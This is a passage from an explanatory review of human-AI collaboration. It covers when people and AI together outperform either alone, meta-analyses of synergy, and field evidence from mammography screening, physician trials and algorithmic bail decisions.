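and accuracy rises with r. For two judges of strength 1, r is 1.41 if ρ is 0, 1.20 if ρ is 0.4, and 1.08 if ρ is 0.7. Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a network, and about 0.7 between two people or two networks. A person therefore gains more from a machine than from a second person of equal skill.

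The gain from combining a person and a machine shrinks as the gap in their skill widens. With a correlation of 0.4, the formula implies that a person adds nothing once their evidence is only 40% as strong as the machine's. Steyvers and colleagues used a harder test than synergy, asking whether a person and a network together beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. The mixed pair did so only within a fairly narrow band where the person and the network had similar accuracy.

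Much of the information about whether to trust the person or the network came from people's confidence ratings and the networks' confidence scores. On the most distorted photographs, the full model was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 63.6% when it used neither side's confidence and did not correct for the categories each side tended to confuse. The networks' scores helped more than the people's ratings, perhaps because people gave one rating while the networks scored all 16 categories. Some researchers in brain-machine collaboration try to read a person's confidence from brain signals instead of asking for it.

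This method needs cases with known answers. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that calibrated probabilities alone are not enough. Any fixed rule that turns two judges' calibrated probabilities into a yes/no decision will sometimes do worse than the less accurate judge, unless it almost always follows the same judge. They suggest that a guarantee is possible when one judge steps in only to correct the other's "obvious" errors.

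Byun and Wilder work out what a person can safely do without knowing how good the AI is. If the person's and the AI's errors are negatively correlated, and the AI's signal has at least some minimum relation to the truth, giving that signal a small weight is guaranteed to help. If the errors are positively correlated, this is guaranteed only when the AI is good enough, or the person's own judgement noisy enough, to outweigh the shared error. Experts whose judgement has little noise can benefit least.

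### When the person sees the AI's answer

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who treats the AI's answer as a second opinion. In one example, a disease affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients. If one of them flags a patient, the probability of disease is only 6.5%. If both do so on separate evidence, it is 83.1%, which might justify a treatment that neither flag would justify alone.

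But suppose both look for the same sign on the same X-ray, so they always agree. The second flag then adds no information, so the probability is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the agreement as independent confirmation will believe it is 83.1%. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect.

In their model, the overlap is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. With low overlap, even a weak AI helps. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse because the person counts the shared information twice, and only a stronger AI improves them. With high overlap, the person does better without the AI until the AI is good enough to decide alone. In all three cases, a sufficiently accurate AI makes better decisions alone than a person using it does.

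That last conclusion depends on people never learning to discount information that they and the AI both have. In the same model, a person who correctly accounted for this overlap could never do worse by seeing the AI's answer. It may therefore help to tell overseers which evidence the AI used, as well as what it concluded.

### The conditions for synergy, checked against clinical data

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, set out exact conditions for synergy in yes/no decisions. They define three properties:

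- Agreement: when the person and the AI give the same answer, it becomes the final decision.
- Human Correction: when the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the person is right more often than not.
- Algorithmic Correction: when it sides with the AI against the person, the AI is right more often than not.

Given Agreement, synergy occurs exactly when both kinds of correction hold. If the AI is more accurate than the person, Human Correction alone determines whether synergy occurs. Human Correction is then the same as the overseer's condition above, because it requires overrides that fix an error, (1 − a)h, to outnumber those that spoil a correct answer, af.

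Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven sets of clinical data. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision. The last two columns below are calculated from their published counts.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Final decision | h/f | a/(1 − a) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
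| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Inflammation, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 7.6 | 2.7 |

Clinicians and AI together outperformed either alone in the three tasks where clinicians were slightly better than the AI, but in none of the four where the AI was better. In those four, the clinicians still did better with the AI than they had alone, but *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that a person can achieve this by always following a better AI.

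The theorems are true by counting, so the data cannot confirm them. In their most general form, the conditions are the definition of synergy with the terms rearranged. An organisation can learn from them what to count, but not how to make people better at overriding the machine.

Campagner and colleagues describe the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it, but their counts suggest that the main problem was clinicians overruling the AI too often. Clinicians who were wrong when the AI was right kept their answer in 59% to 84% of cases, depending on the task, while those who were right when the AI was wrong gave up their answer in only 9% to 15%. The study's design may partly explain this, since people who have already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, and those who see the AI's answer first could behave differently.

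The assumptions behind the conditions don't always hold either. On the spinal X-rays, 26 of 288 final decisions differed from an answer the clinician and the AI had agreed on, which violates Agreement. Sixteen of these changes were for the worse and ten for the better. The team still gained nine percentage points because it settled most disagreements correctly. The study included only seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

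The paper's baseline also assumes that, for a given true answer, the person and the AI err independently. On the colorectal lesions, both were wrong in 13% of cases, about twice the rate expected from independent errors, though differences in difficulty between the two kinds of lesion might explain part of the gap. The main theorem does not depend on this assumption, but the potential for synergy is smaller without it.

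### Chess teams of human and engine

Between 2005 and 2008, eight "freestyle" chess tournaments admitted people, programs, and teams of both. In these teams, known as centaurs, the person made the final decision on each move. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that centaurs consistently took first place, although programs were already stronger than any human.

A comparison of move quality only partly supports this. In Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, freestyle entrants produced 85 of the 100 performances that best matched a later engine's choices, but their errors were slightly larger on average than those of programs playing alone.

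In centaur chess, the human usually decided which program to trust when several disagreed, according to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024). The engines then became so strong that the human's choice was no longer useful. Where the choice between engines matters again, a program makes it.

The decline is less well documented than the early success. In correspondence chess, players may use engines and have days for each move. The forum post *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* suggests with low confidence that people still help by telling the engine which openings to analyse. The personal chess blog *200 Open Games* (2023) describes a human with an engine as at most "very slightly stronger" than the engine alone.

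Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated a human-machine chess team by pairing Maia, a program trained to play like a strong amateur, with Leela, an engine that had learned only by playing itself. When the two disagreed, a third program chose between their moves. Against a common opponent, with a draw counting as half a win, Maia alone scored 0.40 and a version of Leela of similar strength scored 0.35. When the third program was trained on the results of games, the pair scored 0.54.

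The advantage shrank as Shoresh and Loewenstein substituted stronger versions of Leela, and it disappeared in the two most unequal teams. A chooser that could simulate the rest of the game, including the opponent's replies, still found moves by Maia, the weaker player, that improved the result, but no real overseer has such foresight. Maia's moves helped only in a small number of decisive positions, which the ordinary choosers could not find.

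## What do experiments show about people working with AI?

In published experiments, people on average perform better with an AI's help than without it, a result called augmentation. Synergy, where the person and the AI together outperform either one alone, is less common, and on average the pair does worse than the better of the two alone. Single experiments disagree, so the best evidence comes from meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many studies.

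### How a meta-analysis pools studies

One experiment may count correctly read scans while another measures errors in house-price estimates, so researchers first convert the results to a common scale. Studies of people and AI often use Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores in units of standard deviation:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / S.

M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, S is the standard deviation of scores within the groups, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects an upward bias in small samples. Suppose 20 people using a tool average 80, 20 people without it average 75, and the standard deviation is 10. Before correction, the difference is 0.5 standard deviations. J is 0.98, so g is 0.49. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

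A value of g cannot be converted directly into accuracy, because S, the standard deviation, depends on how much the participants differ. The same five-point gain would give a g of nearly 1 if S were 5.

The researchers then take a weighted average, in which each result has the weight

1 / (v + τ²).

Here v is the uncertainty of each result, which is larger for small studies, and τ² is the variance of the true effect across studies. Suppose a small study finds a g of 0.5 with v = 0.04, and a larger one finds −0.1 with v = 0.01. If the true effect were the same in every study, τ² would be 0, the larger study would count four times as much, and the average would be 0.02. If τ² were 0.1, the two would count almost equally and the average would be 0.16.

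One experiment often produces several results, for example when researchers compare three versions of a tool with the same unaided group. Treating these results as independent would make the average seem more certain than it is. A three-level model avoids this by separating variation due to chance, variation within experiments, and variation between experiments.

### Augmentation without synergy

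*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) applied such a model to experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The search returned 5,126 papers, and the 74 that qualified provided 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes.

For augmentation, g was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.74. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. For synergy, g was −0.23, with an interval from −0.39 to −0.07.

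Augmentation is an easy standard to meet. A referee points out in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the paper that Google, Word and Photoshop also help people do better than they would alone. The 0.64 figure for augmentation may also be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern for synergy.

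In the supplement to the paper's preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the pairs score 0.30 above the AI alone on average, although the interval just includes zero. This is compatible with the negative result for synergy, because pairs can score higher on average than both people alone and AI alone, yet lower than the better of the two in every experiment. Suppose the person scores 80 and the AI 60 in one experiment, these scores are reversed in another, and the pair scores 75 in both. The pair's average of 75 is higher than the average of 70 for the person and for the AI, but the better of the two scored 80 in each experiment.

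The test is also slightly too strict. If a person and an AI are equally good, one of them will still score higher by chance in a given experiment, and the pair then has to beat that higher score.

The results varied widely. Vaccaro and colleagues estimated that 97.7% of the variation in synergy came from something other than sampling error. They estimated τ² at 1.19, so the true effects had a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average effect of −0.23. If those effects follow a bell curve, about two in five are positive. Similarly, the pair beat both the person and the AI in 140 of 315 comparisons of accuracy in decision tasks (44%). The average is therefore a poor prediction for any particular system.

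### Who is better alone

Vaccaro and colleagues tried to explain the variation by looking for moderators, which are features of an experiment associated with larger or smaller effects. The table gives their estimates of synergy for three moderators.

| Type of experiment | Synergy (g) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
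| Creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Making a decision | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| AI explained its output | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
| AI gave no explanation | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |

The strongest moderator by far was whether the person or the AI performed better alone. Pairs tended to achieve synergy when the person was better and to lose accuracy when the AI was better. Campagner and colleagues found the same pattern in the seven sets of clinical data they analysed.

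Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong. Participants from the same pool used the same interface on several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. They saw each case with the AI's answer, and some also read a description of how accurate the AI was on cases of that type.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
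| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people working alone did little better than chance. The AI's help raised their accuracy by 14 percentage points, but for every 100 reviews they overturned four more of its correct answers than of its wrong ones. On the bird images, they must have fixed at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 images. Because the AI was equally accurate on both tasks, people needed the same ratio of catch rate to false override rate, about 2.7, to improve on the AI's accuracy. They easily exceeded that ratio on the birds but fell short of it on the reviews.

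There was probably room for improvement on the reviews too. If the person's and the AI's errors had been independent, at least one of the two would have been right on about 88% of the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. This hypothesis is unproven but plausible, since someone who cannot tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for rejecting the AI's answer.

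Part of the pattern has a simpler cause. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Someone who ignored that output would do only as well as they would alone. This helps to explain the losses when the AI was the better performer, but not the gains when the person was.

### Dividing the work

There is less evidence on creating content than on making decisions, with only 34 effect sizes. The interval for synergy in creation tasks includes zero, though the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that writing or drawing combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that the AI does at least as well, so each can do what it is better at. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI both did the whole task, and the person then had to choose between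 the two answers.

Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work in advance. Their average effect for synergy was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the average shows very little, but the cases that Vaccaro and colleagues describe are instructive:

- Physical therapists gave an AI feedback on features of a patient's movement, and the AI then made the assessment. Together they were right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI.
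- A model classified the images on which it was more confident than it expected a person to be, and referred the rest. The system reached 84%, compared with 67% for people and 75% for the AI.
- An AI drafted summaries of online posts, and people edited them. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's own summaries at 4.7 but worse than those people wrote from scratch, at 5.8.

The therapists gave the AI information it lacked and left the final judgement to it, which reverses the usual arrangement. The editors had the final say but did worse than they would have by writing from scratch. Dividing the work therefore does not guarantee synergy, and a person who corrects a machine's draft may be in a worse position than one who contributes earlier.

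### Newer experiments with generative AI

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They used AI agents to search for papers, select them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

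The averages are similar to those in the earlier analysis. For augmentation, g was 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61), and for synergy it was −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). The intervals from the two analyses overlap, so the new result is not good evidence that synergy has become harder to achieve. But it does count against an encouraging trend in the earlier data, where average synergy rose from −0.56 in papers from 2020 to 0.11 in papers from the first half of 2023.

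The estimate of synergy comes from 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments, fewer than a tenth of the total, because most researchers did not measure how well the AI did alone. The few who did may have studied unusual tasks. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight experiments with outlying results, the average changed from −0.35 to −0.20, still clearly below zero.

Augmentation and synergy were both greater when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. People also gained more when the AI was stronger than they were and when it explained its output. Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory. They tested each factor separately, although many occur together, and did not correct for the number of tests, so some differences may be due to chance. Experiments that divided the work may also have had easier tasks or more capable participants. The remaining variation was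 again very large, with 93.8% of the differences in synergy coming from something other than sampling error.

The automation adds another source of error. One OpenAI model screened the abstracts, and another, GPT-6 Astra, read the selected papers and extracted the results. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* warns that AI is less reliable at extracting data than at searching or screening, because it can omit outcomes or invent numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. They also used Claude Fable 5.1, a model from Anthropic, to audit samples of the same size. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in the extracted results. That is reassuring, but with a sample of 30, up to about 10% of all papers could still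 contain errors even if the audit missed nothing.

The new averages resemble those people extracted by hand in 2024, which makes a gross failure of the pipeline less likely. The delay before publication is harder to fix. Peer-reviewed experiments take months or years to appear, so many of the 420 papers probably tested models much weaker than those now in use. As models overtake people on more tasks, more experiments will fall into the group where AI alone does better than people alone, and synergy has been rarest in that group.

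### Feedback and explanations

One reply to these results is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis and recorded whether participants could practise and whether they were told the correct answers. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no outcome feedback (being told the correct answer after each case). Only 10 of the 74 papers included any group that received this feedback.

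Without feedback, a person has no good way to discover which kinds of case the AI gets wrong, and an explanation may not help much. Suppose the AI's explanation for flagging a hotel review is that the praise is vague. A participant who never learns whether the review was fake cannot find out whether vague praise is a reliable sign. With feedback, the participant can start to notice which reasons tend to go with wrong answers.

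The data loosely fit this account. Synergy averaged 0.30 where participants received both explanations and feedback, and −0.31 where they received explanations without feedback. Berger and colleagues report that, among studies with explanations, the data were 21 times more likely if feedback had an effect than if it had none. Among studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. This could explain why explanations appeared useless in the 2024 analysis, which averaged over studies with and without feedback, since most of those studies gave none.

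The estimate of 0.30 is very uncertain. It comes from 24 effect sizes, and its 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability under the model, runs from −0.18 to 0.48. The estimated difference between having feedback and not having it is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. None of the 74 studies tested feedback by giving it to some participants and withholding it from others, so the difference may come from more suitable tasks or better interfaces in the studies that provided feedback. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, adjusting for each of the earlier moderators in turn, and the effect kept the same direction, but this does not rule out unrecorded differences between the studies.

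In case-by-case data from three studies, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI more closely when they had informative signals, but not otherwise. This would reduce the losses from overruling a better AI, but to achieve synergy, people must also learn which cases to decide themselves.

### Whether participants could have decided well

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can blame poor results on people's biases only if a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best decision from the information provided. Of 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those met this standard in at least one experimental condition.

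Hullman and colleagues use the example of people who decide whether to book a flight after seeing its details and an AI's prediction of whether it will be late. Suppose that 20% of flights are late, and that the AI flags 80% of the late ones and 20% of the others. A flagged flight then has a 50% chance of being late. Participants should avoid flagged flights if booking a late flight loses them three points and passing up a punctual one loses them one, but should book them if the penalties are reversed. Participants who do not know how often flights are late, how reliable the flag is or how the researchers score each choice have to guess, and their guesses will differ.

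The best decision can turn out badly. Someone who carries an umbrella because rain is likely has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. Hullman and colleagues would therefore judge participants' decisions against the best choice given what they knew, rather than by the outcome.

This objection weakens common explanations of the missing synergy, such as the claim that people trust AI too much or too little. It casts less doubt on the averages, because pairs that scored lower than the AI did so whatever the reason. But if the reason was poor instructions, better instructions might remove the loss. Radiologists also have to guess, as the participants did, if their hospital does not tell them how often the tool misses a bleed, or how many false alarms the hospital would accept to avoid one miss.

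### What the averages say about professional overseers

The likely effect of adding the head-scan tool depends on whether the hospital's radiologists or the tool are more accurate alone. If the radiologists are more accurate, adding the tool will probably help, and the pair may well be more accurate than either alone. If the tool is more accurate, the hospital should expect the pair to be less accurate on average than the tool alone, unless it has evidence to the contrary. An upgrade can make the tool more accurate than the radiologists, so good results with an old version are weak evidence about a new one. A hospital cannot tell which case applies if it has never measured the tool's accuracy alone. Vaccaro, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, adds that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work.

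Expertise alone does not seem to solve the problem. In the 2024 analysis, the average for synergy was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts, though the estimate for experts was less certain. However, experts usually work under different conditions in experiments than in their jobs. A radiologist may use the same tool for years, know the patient's history, consult a colleague and bear responsibility for the result. These conditions could make her better at spotting the tool's errors, or worse if she stops looking for them after years of correct outputs. An average from single sessions of about 30 cases cannot show which effect is stronger, and trials in hospitals and courts are better evidence.

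The experiments also provide little evidence about people on the loop, because in nearly all of them a person decided each case after seeing the AI's output.

The experiments also don't measure protection against rare disasters, which is often the main reason for having an overseer. A referee for Nature Human Behaviour objected that institutions keep people in high-stakes decisions because they worry about unusual cases, and that even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a software system. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point. The available experiments could hardly detect such protection, because if a catastrophic failure occurs once in 1,000 cases, a set of 30 cases has only about a 3% chance of containing one.

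## Does human review improve decisions in hospitals and courts?

Studies of working professionals give mixed results. In Swedish breast screening, radiologists who used an AI tool found more cancers than those who did not. In American bail hearings, a risk score barely changed outcomes in one county. In a large city, most judges who overruled a similar score did worse than the score would have done alone. Most of these studies lack one of the three measurements needed to test for synergy.

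### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) in Sweden's screening programme. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could select the mammograms that need two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could also use the program's output to help find suspicious areas.

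This form of referral is cautious because a person still reads every image and the AI determines only whether a second person reads it too. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, this approach reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, which implies that about one examination in eight had two readers. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, with no significant rise in false positives.

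Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

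The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and the upper limit of 1.18 is just within that margin. They did not show that it was better, since the data are consistent with anything from a 35% fall in interval cancers to an 18% rise. The news site ecancer nevertheless reported, in *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%.

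The evidence for better detection is stronger. Screening caught 80.5% of all cancers with AI and 73.8% without (sensitivity), and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups (specificity). But most of the gain came from extra cancers found at screening, about 1.4 per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. The remaining extra cancers might have appeared at a later screening, or never. Most were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the expert panel takes as a sign of real benefit. That is plausible, although cancers that would never have become dangerous also tend to be small.

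MASAI compared people using AI with people alone, so it demonstrates augmentation but cannot test synergy. It also changed both the number of readers and the help each reader received, and the results do not show how much each change contributed.

A Norwegian study of past mammograms, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, gives some idea of how the AI could perform alone. The version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. If people had read only the top-scoring examinations, they would have missed the other 13%. The same version also gave its top score to 45% of the interval cancers, which the radiologists had not caught. The program and the radiologists therefore miss partly different cancers, so using both could find more than using either alone.

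In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, so it could not influence their first readings. If the AI's risk score passed a set level, the examination went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had selected it, so they could not dismiss the AI's warning before discussing it together. This arrangement did better than conventional reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

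### Doctors who see the AI's answer

More often, a doctor sees the AI's prediction and then decides. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that varied whether professional radiologists saw AI predictions and whether they saw contextual information the AI lacked. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the AI predictions did not.

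The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, which Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect. The same radiologist can make both errors, dismissing the AI too readily when it disagrees and becoming too confident when it agrees. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, the best design gives cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

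Trials with language models also began with a disappointing result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with conventional resources, such as reference works, or with those resources plus a language model. They also tested the model alone. Physicians with access to the model scored only two percentage points higher than those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with only conventional resources (95% confidence interval 2 to 30), so the physicians who could use it missed most of its advantage.

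The physicians may have used the AI badly. Everett, Bunning and colleagues observe in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* that early studies mostly treated the AI as a tool rather than an active collaborator. A physician who asks the model only about one detail will not learn that it would have diagnosed the whole case differently.

A later randomised trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, had a better result. Between November 2023 and April 2024, 92 physicians answered questions about which tests to order and how to treat the patient in five complex cases. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the physicians who could use GPT-4, an OpenAI model, did significantly better than those with conventional resources alone. The trial shows that GPT-4 helped the physicians, but not whether they did better than GPT-4 would have done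 alone.

Newer models have widened the gap between AI and unaided physicians. In a study summarised by Epocrates, a medical reference service, a newer model working alone had a median score of 89% on management cases. Physicians using GPT-4 scored 41%, and physicians using conventional resources scored 34%. No physicians used the newer model, so the study does not show how well they would do with it. The results suggest that a physician who overrules such a model on a written case will usually be wrong. But a written case contains everything the examiners consider relevant, so the physician has no additional knowledge of the patient to contribute.

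### What a detained defendant would have done

A biopsy or a later diagnosis usually shows whether a radiologist was right about a cancer. Errors in bail decisions are harder to count. The judge must predict whether an arrested person would miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. The court can check that prediction only if the judge releases the person, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the decisions under study determine which cases have a known outcome.

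The conclusion can depend on what detained defendants would have done if released, which researchers cannot observe. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could overrule an algorithm. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on how many of the detained defendants, from none to all, would have offended.

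A randomised trial solves part of the problem. Suppose judges see a risk score in a random half of cases. In each half, let

- b be the share of defendants who must pay cash bail;
- n be the share whom the judge releases without it and the police then arrest for a new crime;
- q be the share who would be arrested for a new crime if everyone were released without cash bail.

Of the people who would offend, q − n received cash bail. The share who received it needlessly is therefore b − (q − n). Adding the two kinds of error gives

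total errors = n + b − (q − n) = 2n + b − q.

Nobody knows q, the number of people who would be arrested again if everyone were released, but random assignment makes it the same on average in hearings with and without the score, so it cancels when researchers subtract one error total from the other. Suppose that in 1,000 hearings without the score, judges set cash bail for 250 people, and 150 of those released are arrested again. In 1,000 hearings with the score, judges set cash bail for 260 people, and 145 of those released are arrested again. The change in errors is 2 × (−5) + 10 = 0. The score prevented five errors, because five fewer released people were arrested again, and caused five, because five of the ten additional people given cash bail would not have offended.

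### A randomised trial of a bail score

Researchers ran a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At a person's first court appearance, a court commissioner, who acts as the judge, either released them on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or set cash bail. In a random half of hearings, the commissioner saw the Public Safety Assessment. This algorithm uses age and criminal history to score the risk of missed court dates, new crime and new violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

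In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The table uses the counts from an earlier version of the paper.

| | Both chose signature bond | Only the algorithm chose cash bail | Only the commissioner chose cash bail | Both chose cash bail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commissioner did not see the score | 510 | 195 | 89 | 149 |
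| Commissioner saw the score | 543 | 162 | 70 | 173 |

Seeing the score reduced disagreement from 30.1% to 24.5% of cases. The share of people facing cash bail hardly changed, at 25.2% without the score and 25.6% with it. The commissioner's decisions did not become significantly more accurate.

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could estimate a range for its performance. When the commissioner and the algorithm agree, they make the same errors, so only their disagreements affect the comparison. In 195 of the hearings without the score, the commissioner released someone for whom the algorithm recommended cash bail, and the researchers know how those people behaved. They don't know how people would have behaved if released in the 89 cases where only the commissioner chose cash bail. By considering the best and worst possibilities for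 such cases, they found that the algorithm alone would have imposed significantly more needless cash bail than the commissioner.

Whether that makes the commissioner better depends on how bad each kind of error is. If needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested for a new crime, the commissioner did better in these data. At lower ratios, the data do not show which was better. Ben-Michael and colleagues also had Llama 3, Meta's language model, make the decisions from the same inputs as the Public Safety Assessment. It too was harsher than the commissioner and would have imposed more needless cash bail.

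They describe their analysis as an illustration of the method, not the trial's final result. The final report, which Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, reaches a similar conclusion about the commissioners. The commissioners did respond to the score. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. But across all defendants, 28% were charged with or arrested for a new crime when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 27% when the commissioner did not. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly between the two groups either.

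Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The algorithm may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high risk scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Bail may also have had little effect. The researchers estimate that it changed the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people. If so, even perfect predictions could hardly have improved the outcomes they measured.

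### Judges who overrule the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases in a large city on the US east coast between 2016 and 2020. All 62 judges saw an algorithm's risk scores and its recommendation to release or detain. They overruled it in 18% of cases, including more than half of those in which it recommended detention. The study compares the decisions judges made using the algorithm with those the algorithm would have made alone, but does not measure how the judges would have done without it.

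A lenient judge will see more new arrests than a strict one even if both predict equally well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with a version of the algorithm that released the same share of defendants. For a judge who released 80%, the algorithm would have released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

To answer that, the study had to estimate the missing outcomes. Courts in the city assign cases to judges almost at random within each shift, so the judges see similar defendants. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, one judge releases 80% and 14% of those released offend or miss court, while another releases 90% and 16% do. Extending a straight line through these two points to a release rate of 100% gives an estimated rate of 18% for the whole group. The study did this with many judges and many score levels. The method relies on the line continuing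 in the same way beyond the data, but other ways of extending it gave similar results.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. On average, their overrides raised the rate of new arrests and missed court dates by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, which is evidence that their discretion added something useful.

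The better judges had about as much experience as the others and overruled the algorithm about as often for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

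These results don't necessarily contradict those from Dane County, where the algorithm alone did worse than the commissioner on needless cash bail, because the two studies tested different things. The Dane County researchers tested the algorithm's actual recommendations, which called for cash bail much more often than the commissioner did. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which tests only how well the algorithm ranks people by risk. An algorithm could rank people well and still recommend too much detention because its designers set the threshold too low. The studies also used different algorithms, and the one in the city study had been developed and tested on local defendants.

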